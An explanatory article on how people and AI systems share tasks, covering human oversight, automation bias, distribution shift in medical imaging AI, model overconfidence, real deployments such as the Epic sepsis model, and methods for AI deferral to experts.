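# When people and AI systems share a task: changed conditions, sudden handovers and missed errors

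## What does it mean for a person and an AI to be reliable together?

A human-AI system is a person and an AI component working on one task, such as a radiologist with a program that marks suspect areas on an X-ray, a driver in a car that steers itself on the motorway, or a programmer with a software agent that edits code. Patients and passengers depend on the joint result, which is hard to predict from the quality of each part. Even an accurate program does harm when its user accepts its rare mistakes, while a mediocre one can help a user who knows when to ignore it.

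Organisations often deploy AI systems on the assumption that a person will correct the AI, take over from it or stop it when it fails. Testing that assumption means observing the person and the AI together over many cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat reliability as a property of a repeated process, in which the task, the AI and the rules for consulting it stay the same from case to case, though the people may change. One good diagnosis is very little evidence of how reliable such a process is. On their reading of the literature, little is known about how well a good record holds up after the AI is updated.

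### Three ways of sharing the work

Suppose a hospital buys an AI to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and a radiologist decides. She sees its verdict beside the image and writes the report herself. Experimenters have mostly studied this arrangement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed human-AI systems and found that in more than 95% of them, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input.

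Alternatively, the AI acts and the radiologist supervises. Reports on images that it classes as normal go straight to the ward, and she can stop or amend them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the deciding radiologist as a gate and the supervising one as a switch. If she does nothing, no report goes out when she is a gate, but the AI's report takes effect when she is a switch. Older scales that grade automation by degree treat this difference as just another step. On one of them, the computer acts at level 5 if the person approves and at level 6 unless the person vetoes within a set time, so silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off is still a gate however routinely the person clicks it, so having a gate doesn't prove that the person is paying attention.

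Control can also pass between the two. For example, the AI may report the images it can deal with and leave the rest to the radiologist, or a car may drive itself until it reaches the limits of its system and the driver resumes control. A handover is any such transfer of a decision or of control from machine to person, or back. A deferral is a handover in which an AI declines to answer a single case and passes it on. A takeover request is a moving car's signal that the driver must resume control. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and found that "handover" and "takeover" were sometimes used as synonyms and sometimes for different halves of the event. It proposes using "handover" for the side giving up control and "takeover" for the side taking it on.

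One person may be in several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system, can judge its output and can intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that someone has been given the job and has the training and authority to do it. They list three aims, from easiest to hardest: to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, to spot the AI's errors and decide whether to override them, or to intervene so selectively that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

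### Missing what the machine missed

A person overseeing an AI can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. For example, the AI passes an X-ray with a small tumour as normal, and so does the radiologist. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output without checking it or despite other evidence, as when the AI flags a harmless shadow and the radiologist orders a scan.

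The definitions come from work on cockpit automation. Skitka tested this work in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, and half the students had an aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students who had never had one. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted gauges the students knew were always accurate. On average, students followed 3.92 of these instructions. Researchers call the tendency behind both kinds of error automation bias. Despite these errors, the aided students responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 against 84.

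### When the hospital changes

If the X-ray AI is moved to a second hospital, the scanner and the patients will be different. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases an AI was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) define it as a difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) in training and in use, where X is the image and Y is the correct answer. Distribution shift has three main kinds.

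*Changed inputs.* In covariate shift, the mix of images, P(X), changes, while the correct answer for a given image, P(Y|X), stays the same. The standard example in medicine is a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies it this way. Castro and colleagues prefer, with some reason, to separate a change of patients from a change of scanner. If only the patients differ, and the labels are readings of the images, what the AI has learned remains valid as long as its training covered such patients. A new scanner, however, changes how the same anatomy looks.

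*Changed frequency of outcomes.* Disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but diseased and healthy chests look as they did before. Suppose the AI catches 90% of abnormal images and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. If 500 of 1,000 images are abnormal, it raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones. If only 100 are abnormal, it raises 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from 90% to 50%, even though the AI hasn't changed. Engineers can correct for this kind of shift if the hospital knows its new rate of disease.

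When the relation between input and outcome, P(Y|X), changes, the same image calls for a different answer. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccination to predict which COVID-19 patients would die. Once most patients had been vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate their risk. A change in what doctors count as abnormal has a similar effect, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for it except recalibrating the labels or labelling images again.

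These kinds of change overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) is proportional to P(X|Y) × P(Y), so when a disease becomes rarer, an ambiguous image also becomes less likely to show it. Moving a system to a new setting also tends to bring several changes at once. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a chest X-ray AI's F1 score dropped from 0.831 to 0.653 when it went into use at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. F1 falls when a system misses abnormal images or flags normal ones. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's test cases. By a rough calculation, that change alone would take F1 from 0.83 to about 0.74, if the AI was equally accurate on normal and abnormal images and its first test had the same mix as its training set. Other differences may explain the rest. The training images came from two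 types of X-ray equipment, while the hospital used one. Many of the missed cases were broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. The hospital's radiologists also had clinical information beyond the image, which may have altered the judgments used to score the AI.

A shift does not always do harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers in ways that left their outputs practically unchanged, and a monitor of those representations raised the alarm every time. A silent failure, which the system does not signal, is the reverse case and is more dangerous. The AI in the second hospital, for example, prints "normal" under an unfamiliar image just as it does under a familiar one.

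How well a person and an AI work together can change too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which the best weights for combining human and AI judgements were chosen on some topics and then applied to a topic left out. The study also measured how closely the two sets of judgements moved together, using their covariance divided by the variance of the AI's judgements. On a set of forecasting questions, large changes in this figure sometimes accompanied the changes in performance on the new topic. This link is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that a radiologist and an AI who worked well together in the first hospital would do so in the second, even if she moved with the machine.

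### Two standards of success

Judging whether oversight works requires a comparison. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave physicians a heart-sound AI that grew steadily worse, describes two. Oversight succeeds if the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or it succeeds if they do at least as well as the same person without the AI.

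These can differ, as invented figures for the two hospitals show. Suppose that in both hospitals the radiologist keeps 96% of the AI's correct verdicts and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Working alone, she would be right on 85% of images in either hospital.

| Per 1,000 images | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 950 | 700 |
| Radiologist alone is right | 850 | 850 |
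| Correct AI verdicts she keeps | 912 | 672 |
| Wrong AI verdicts she corrects | 20 | 120 |
| Pair is right | 932 | 792 |
| Pair beats the AI alone? | No | Yes |
| Pair at least matches the radiologist alone? | Yes | No |

In the first hospital she overturns 38 of the AI's correct verdicts and corrects 20 of its wrong ones, so the AI would have done better without her. In the second hospital she corrects 120 wrong verdicts and overturns 28 correct ones, so by the first standard she has become a valuable safeguard. But she also accepts 180 wrong verdicts, through errors of omission or commission, so by the second standard her patients would be better off without the AI.

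If a is the AI's accuracy, k the share of its correct verdicts she keeps and c the share of its wrong ones she corrects, the pair's accuracy is ak + (1 − a)c. With her current k and c, the pair meets both standards only while the AI is right on between about 80% and 91% of images. Unless she notices the change and adjusts, the pair will be less accurate than the AI alone if the AI improves beyond that range, and less accurate than she would be alone if the AI falls below it.

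Both outcomes occur in experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one in which people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone reached 73% and the two together reached 69%. This result meets the second standard but not the first. In another experiment with the same design, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help from an AI that was 73% accurate, which meets both standards. Researchers use the term "complementarity" when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

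The right standard depends on the alternative. A hospital that would otherwise let the AI report alone should ask whether adding a radiologist improves the results, while one that would otherwise rely on radiologists should ask whether adding the AI makes their results worse. Where law or safety rules out full automation, the second comparison is the practical one. Neither comparison shows whether the results are good enough because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, two poor judges can achieve complementarity, doing better together than either does alone, and still perform poorly. Both comparisons also require knowing the correct answers, which usually become known only after the decision, if at all.

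### Where the problem was first stated

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the difficulty at a conference in September 1982. The published version, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

She begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of jobs that the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

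Taking over requires skills that decay without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may control the process like a novice, overcorrecting and making it swing. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which demands more skill than ordinary running does. Their knowledge also fades, since people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

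The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act at once has no time to do this and has to decide on minimal information.

Even keeping watch is difficult for an operator. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The automatic controller may also mask a problem by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, which is why she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for rejecting its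 decisions, so she concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because the less often a system needs a person, the less practice that person gets. Her proposed remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown where that is cheap and simple. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" to mean any solution that makes its problem worse, and applies the idea to her own discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

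Bainbridge based her argument on plants whose computers followed rules written by people, and she offered no measurements of her own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, and contend that using them weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. How far the argument applies elsewhere depends on how people and AI systems share the work. A radiologist who takes advice from an AI still reads every image, and so stays in practice. One who receives only the images that the AI cannot handle is much closer to Bainbridge's operator, because she no longer sees the easy cases on which she learned the job.

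## Why does an AI fail when conditions change, and how do people change them?

A neural network learns to read chest X-rays by repeated correction. Its developers feed it an image, compare its output with the recorded diagnosis and adjust its weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of images, the weights favour any feature that helps to predict the recorded diagnosis. Some of these features are signs of disease, but others, such as the marks a particular scanner leaves on its images, only accompany disease in the training images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions.

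### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) traced one shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, or both. They then tested the networks on new images from those hospitals and from a third hospital system in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's.

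This difference makes the hospital a powerful clue. By Bayes' rule:

odds of pneumonia given the image = odds at that hospital × (frequency of such images with pneumonia ÷ frequency without it)

Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at the NIH. If a faint shadow is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, seeing one doubles the odds to 1.04 at Mount Sinai (a probability of 51%) and to 0.024 at the NIH (2%). On these images, a network that recognises the hospital can give better answers than one that examines only the lungs, so training pushes the network to recognise the hospital.

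Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency department images without a single error. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

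The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. When tested on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

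Indiana differed in other ways too and supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the drop there may have had causes other than the shortcut. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how those cases were split between the two hospitals. When the split was even, AUC was 0.739 on the home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1% of the NIH's had pneumonia, the shortcut raised AUC to 0.899 on the home hospitals, where developers normally test, but AUC in Indiana fell to 0.641.

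Treatment can also give a network a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes as a typical shortcut for networks that detect the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, such a network might miss patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a machine used only on the COVID ward could have provided a similar shortcut, according to *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

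The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a network's ability to identify the scanner does not show that its diagnosis depends on the scanner. Forcing the network to ignore the scanner does not always help, either. If the sickest patients go to one machine, the scanner carries some real information about severity, which the network may then lose.

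### What the doctor sees after the move

Suppose the first hospital X-rays its ward patients with a portable machine and its outpatients with a fixed one, and pneumonia is as common in these groups as it was at Mount Sinai and the NIH, respectively. An AI trained there learns to combine the shadow in the lung with signs of which machine took the picture. The second hospital uses one new scanner for everybody. If its pictures resemble those of the portable machine, an outpatient with a faint shadow gets a pneumonia score of 51% when the true figure is about 2%. If they resemble those of the fixed machine, a ward patient with the same shadow gets 2% when the true figure is 51%, and the AI prints "normal". In both cases, the doctor gets no warning that one of the AI's two clues has become unreliable.

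An AI's threshold for flagging images can also work poorly at a new hospital. The AI flags an image when its score passes this threshold, which developers set using images from the original hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks still ranked patients fairly well. On the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford datasets shared, the better network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But using its original threshold for fluid in the lungs, that network caught 42.4% of cases at the NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford. For some other findings, the networks caught more cases than before, so the mix of errors differed at each hospital.

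Developers often add a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced the result, hoping that doctors will notice when the AI has relied on the wrong part. Chapagai and colleagues found little support for this hope. The heatmap's hottest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for at most 57.5% of findings, while a single point marked by other radiologists did so for 88.8%. Measuring how much the heatmap concentrated on the chest barely helped to identify wrong results once the network's confidence was taken into account.

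### Why confidence need not fall

A network computes its confidence from the same features as its answer. In a simple yes-or-no classifier, the last layer adds up the evidence from all the features into a number z, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 50%, a z of 2 gives 88% and a z of 6 gives 99.8%. Each feature raises or lowers z, and no term in the sum measures how unfamiliar the image is. A portable-looking image adds the same amount to z whether or not the patient comes from a ward.

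Networks that choose among several diagnoses usually convert their scores into shares that add up to 100%, even when a patient has a disease that is not on the list. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that a classifier always errs on such cases, because it can only answer from its list.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result for a common family of networks. These networks are made of linear pieces, meaning that within any one region of possible inputs, the output is a linear function of the input. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the key step: beyond some distance, the input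 stays within a single piece for good. From there on,

z = t(v · x) + a

where v and a are fixed. Unless v · x happens to be zero, z grows without limit in one direction or the other, and confidence approaches 100% just where the network has seen no data at all.

The theorem has limits in medicine. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that pixels have a smallest and a largest value, so an image cannot move away from the training data indefinitely. A new scanner also moves images only a short way from that data. The proof still shows that ordinary training gives these networks no general tendency to become less confident as inputs become stranger. Developers have to add that tendency, and Hein and colleagues did so with a training method that lowered confidence on distant inputs without harming accuracy on the original task.

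Developers more often adjust the confidence figures after training. They aim for calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A popular method, temperature scaling, divides z by a constant T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. Developers choose T using images from the original source, so it may not suit images from another.

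Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by applying 80 kinds and degrees of distortion, such as blur, to ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling worked on clean images, but the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the distortion increased. Averaging several separately trained networks worked better on distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, most methods still gave highly confident predictions when the researchers substituted images that were not digits.

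Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in X-ray networks in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks at one hospital system to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on images from another. AUC fell by 7 to 13 points, and the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.83. The networks had been slightly underconfident at the first hospital system, so temperature scaling set T below 1, which raised their average confidence in wrong answers at the second to between 0.74 and 0.86.

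A well-calibrated system can still make confident errors. If it is 90% sure of everything and right 90% of the time, it makes all its errors at 90% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was small for collapsed lungs, at 2 to 5 percentage points, but it was 10 to 18 points for fluid, where temperature scaling did not reduce it. The results are also a warning to buyers, because the network that was better at detecting collapsed lungs at the first hospital was the worse of the two at the second.

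### Two systems in the field

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified 183 patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

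Epic Systems, the developer, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, and part of the gap comes from this stricter test instead of from different patients, but the test is closer to what a hospital needs. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. Like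 the chest drain, they appear after somebody has already noticed the problem.

COVID-19 suddenly changed the conditions in which the same model was used. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

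In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. No single alert threshold would have suited all four systems, because to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

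Google's screening system for diabetic eye disease had a different problem in Thailand. It could find signs of the disease in retinal photographs with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. Patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that were trying the system.

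Developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet delayed the other images. At one clinic, the nurses screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

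The system rejected images unlike those it was built for instead of silently misjudging them, as a cautious designer would want, but the clinics had no good way to handle the rejections. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the lead researcher explains that her team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The system remained accurate in clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial with 7,651 patients in a national screening programme, reports 94.7% accuracy for disease that threatened sight, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard.

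### Shifts that people cause

The nurses in Thailand retook photographs that the system rejected, and sometimes edited them, so its rejections changed the images it received next. People change an AI's conditions whenever they work with it, even if the hospital, the scanner and the patients stay the same.

Changing an AI agent's partner also changes its conditions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves scored well with those copies but much worse with people. They had come to depend on their partner doing what a copy would do, such as taking the expected route around the kitchen, and had no practice with partners who took another route. Agents that practised with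 a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with people.

This problem affects cooperation more than competition. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an optimal strategy loses nothing if the opponent blunders. But in a game where two cooks share a kitchen, a strategy that is optimal with a perfect partner can fail completely with an imperfect one, because the score depends on both cooks. Using a model of human play solves only part of the problem, because the model reflects the people whose games were used to build it, and the next partner may play differently.

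Chatbot users supply the input themselves. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but volunteers who used them for help got worse results than with a Google search because of how they phrased their questions. A written test case normally contains the facts needed for a diagnosis, while someone describing their own symptoms has to guess which facts matter.

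An AI can also alter the records that developers later use to test or retrain it. The 2026 sepsis study by Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. An alert may prompt a clinician to place those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. The record then shows sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They doubt the effect was large, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived, and the old version had already been raising alerts.

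Good alerts can distort the record in the other direction. If a warning leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as false. A hospital with only its own records may be unable to tell which effect is larger.

The chest X-ray AI shows how such a loop can hide an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are abnormal, and the AI catches 90 and misses 10, most of them broken ribs. If images classed as normal go straight to the ward without a radiologist's reading, the records list those 10 as normal too. When checked against these records, the AI will appear to have caught every abnormal image. If the developers train the next version on them, it will learn to class broken ribs as normal. Only information from outside the loop, such as a second reading or a patient who comes back in pain, can correct this. Current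 checks on radiology AI often depend on knowing the correct answers and tend to be ad hoc, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

### What larger and more general models have changed

The detailed X-ray tests above used small networks by 2026 standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adapt it to a particular task. There is still little evidence on how well these models perform at a new hospital. For example, developers have trained chest X-ray systems largely on adults. *From Adults to Children* (2026) compares six foundation models with two older networks on children's X-rays, and describes how such models behave under this shift as "poorly characterized".

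Making models larger may not be enough to remove shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites tests on four public X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust, and the data mattered more than the design. Some newer models learn from images paired with radiologists' written reports. According to *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), this pairing can make the problem worse, because the image and the report may both reflect the habits of the hospital they came from.

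Some deployment practices have adapted to changing conditions. Google Research reports in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that researchers adjusted its AI's threshold to suit local conditions during a trial at 12 screening sites in London. For AI that reads tissue slides, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new model of scanner as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive re-validation.

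General language models have clearly become more capable and their confidence more informative, but that confidence is still too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, although models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. The training in *CALIBER* (2026) made models' stated confidence better calibrated on mathematics problems, and part of the improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, though the paper says that calibration on unfamiliar tasks "remains challenging".

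Research mathematics tests a model on questions without known answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then estimate its chance on each. It settled some, and had tended to give those higher chances than the ones it failed on, but its estimates were far too high overall. The selection probably exaggerates this overconfidence, because choosing problems by the model's own estimates brings in many whose difficulty it has underestimated. People make much the same selection when they assign an agent tasks based on its own estimates of what it can do.

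## Can an AI tell when to hand a decision to a person?

An AI that is bad at some cases can still be useful if it passes those cases to someone who is better at them. The chest X-ray AI might report 800 of 1,000 images itself and leave the other 200 to the radiologist. Whether this helps depends on how the AI picks the 200 and how well the radiologist reads them.

### Answering only above a threshold

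The simplest method is selective prediction, in which the AI answers when its confidence is above a threshold and declines otherwise. Research on it goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. In the basic version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for declining. If the AI's answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the AI should answer only when p is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% confident.

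Suppose the X-ray AI would be right on 850 of 1,000 images if it answered them all. With a threshold, it answers 800 and gets 760 of them right, which is 95%. It would have got 90 of the 200 it declines right. If the radiologist reads those 200 with 90% accuracy, the pair gets 940 right. But if these images are hard for her too and she is right on only 40% of them, the pair gets 840 right, and the hospital would have done better to let the AI answer everything. The fixed cost c is the same in both cases.

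### Comparing the AI with the expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the AI takes the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under selective prediction, the model passes these cases to a doctor because its confidence is low. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases. They also proved that selective prediction is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

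Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule. They start from the loss of the AI and the expert together:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

In this formula, x is the case, such as an X-ray, and y is the correct answer. The classifier's answer is h(x) and the expert's is m. The function r(x) is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it defers. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. L is therefore the share of cases the pair gets wrong, counting the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases she receives.

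To minimise L, the classifier should give the most probable answer, and the AI should defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this case. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the best classifier's chance of being right. The proof is that deferring leads to an error with probability 1 − P(m = y | x), keeping the case leads to one with probability 1 − max P(y | x), and the rule picks the option with the smaller probability. If the expert's time has a cost, the AI subtracts it from the left side. The expert can outperform even the best possible classifier because she may know things the AI does not, such as the patient's history.

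Mozannar and Sontag show that training a classifier together with the deferral rule can work better than training it alone and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the expert's. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The classifier can only separate healthy from sick with a straight line. When developers train it alone, the line is fitted to both groups and suits neither well. When they train it together with the deferral rule, the system can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct diagnosis on every case, and raises the score of "defer" whenever the expert got that case right, so it requires a record of the expert's answers.

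The method may give poor estimates of how good the expert is. In theory, the share s of the total score that goes to "defer" should equal q/(1 + q), where q is the expert's chance of being right. This means q = s/(1 − s), which is more than 100% whenever s is above one half. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested this with a simulated expert on everyday photographs and got estimates above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. The AI may still defer the right cases, since the rule depends only on which score is larger, but such estimates can't be used to judge the risk of a deferral. Their alternative gives each option its own yes-or-no output, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. It reduced the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points, without reducing overall accuracy.

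### Confident errors that never reach the expert

Suppose the X-ray AI reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 images, and the radiologist would be right on 85% of them. The AI keeps them all. If its confidence is accurate, it makes 100 errors where she would have made 150, so the rule has worked.

The hospital then buys a new scanner. The AI's true accuracy on such images drops to 60%, but it still reports 90%, since a network's confidence does not necessarily fall when its inputs change. Because 90% is still above the radiologist's 85%, the rule leaves the images with the AI, which makes 400 errors. The radiologist would have made 150, assuming the new scanner does not affect her accuracy. If the AI had reported 60%, the rule would have sent her all of these images. Instead, she receives no more cases than before, so she has no reason to suspect a problem.

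A stricter threshold would solve only part of the problem. If the AI deferred everything below 95% confidence, the radiologist would receive these images, along with many others that the AI reads correctly. She still would not see the errors the AI makes at 98%.

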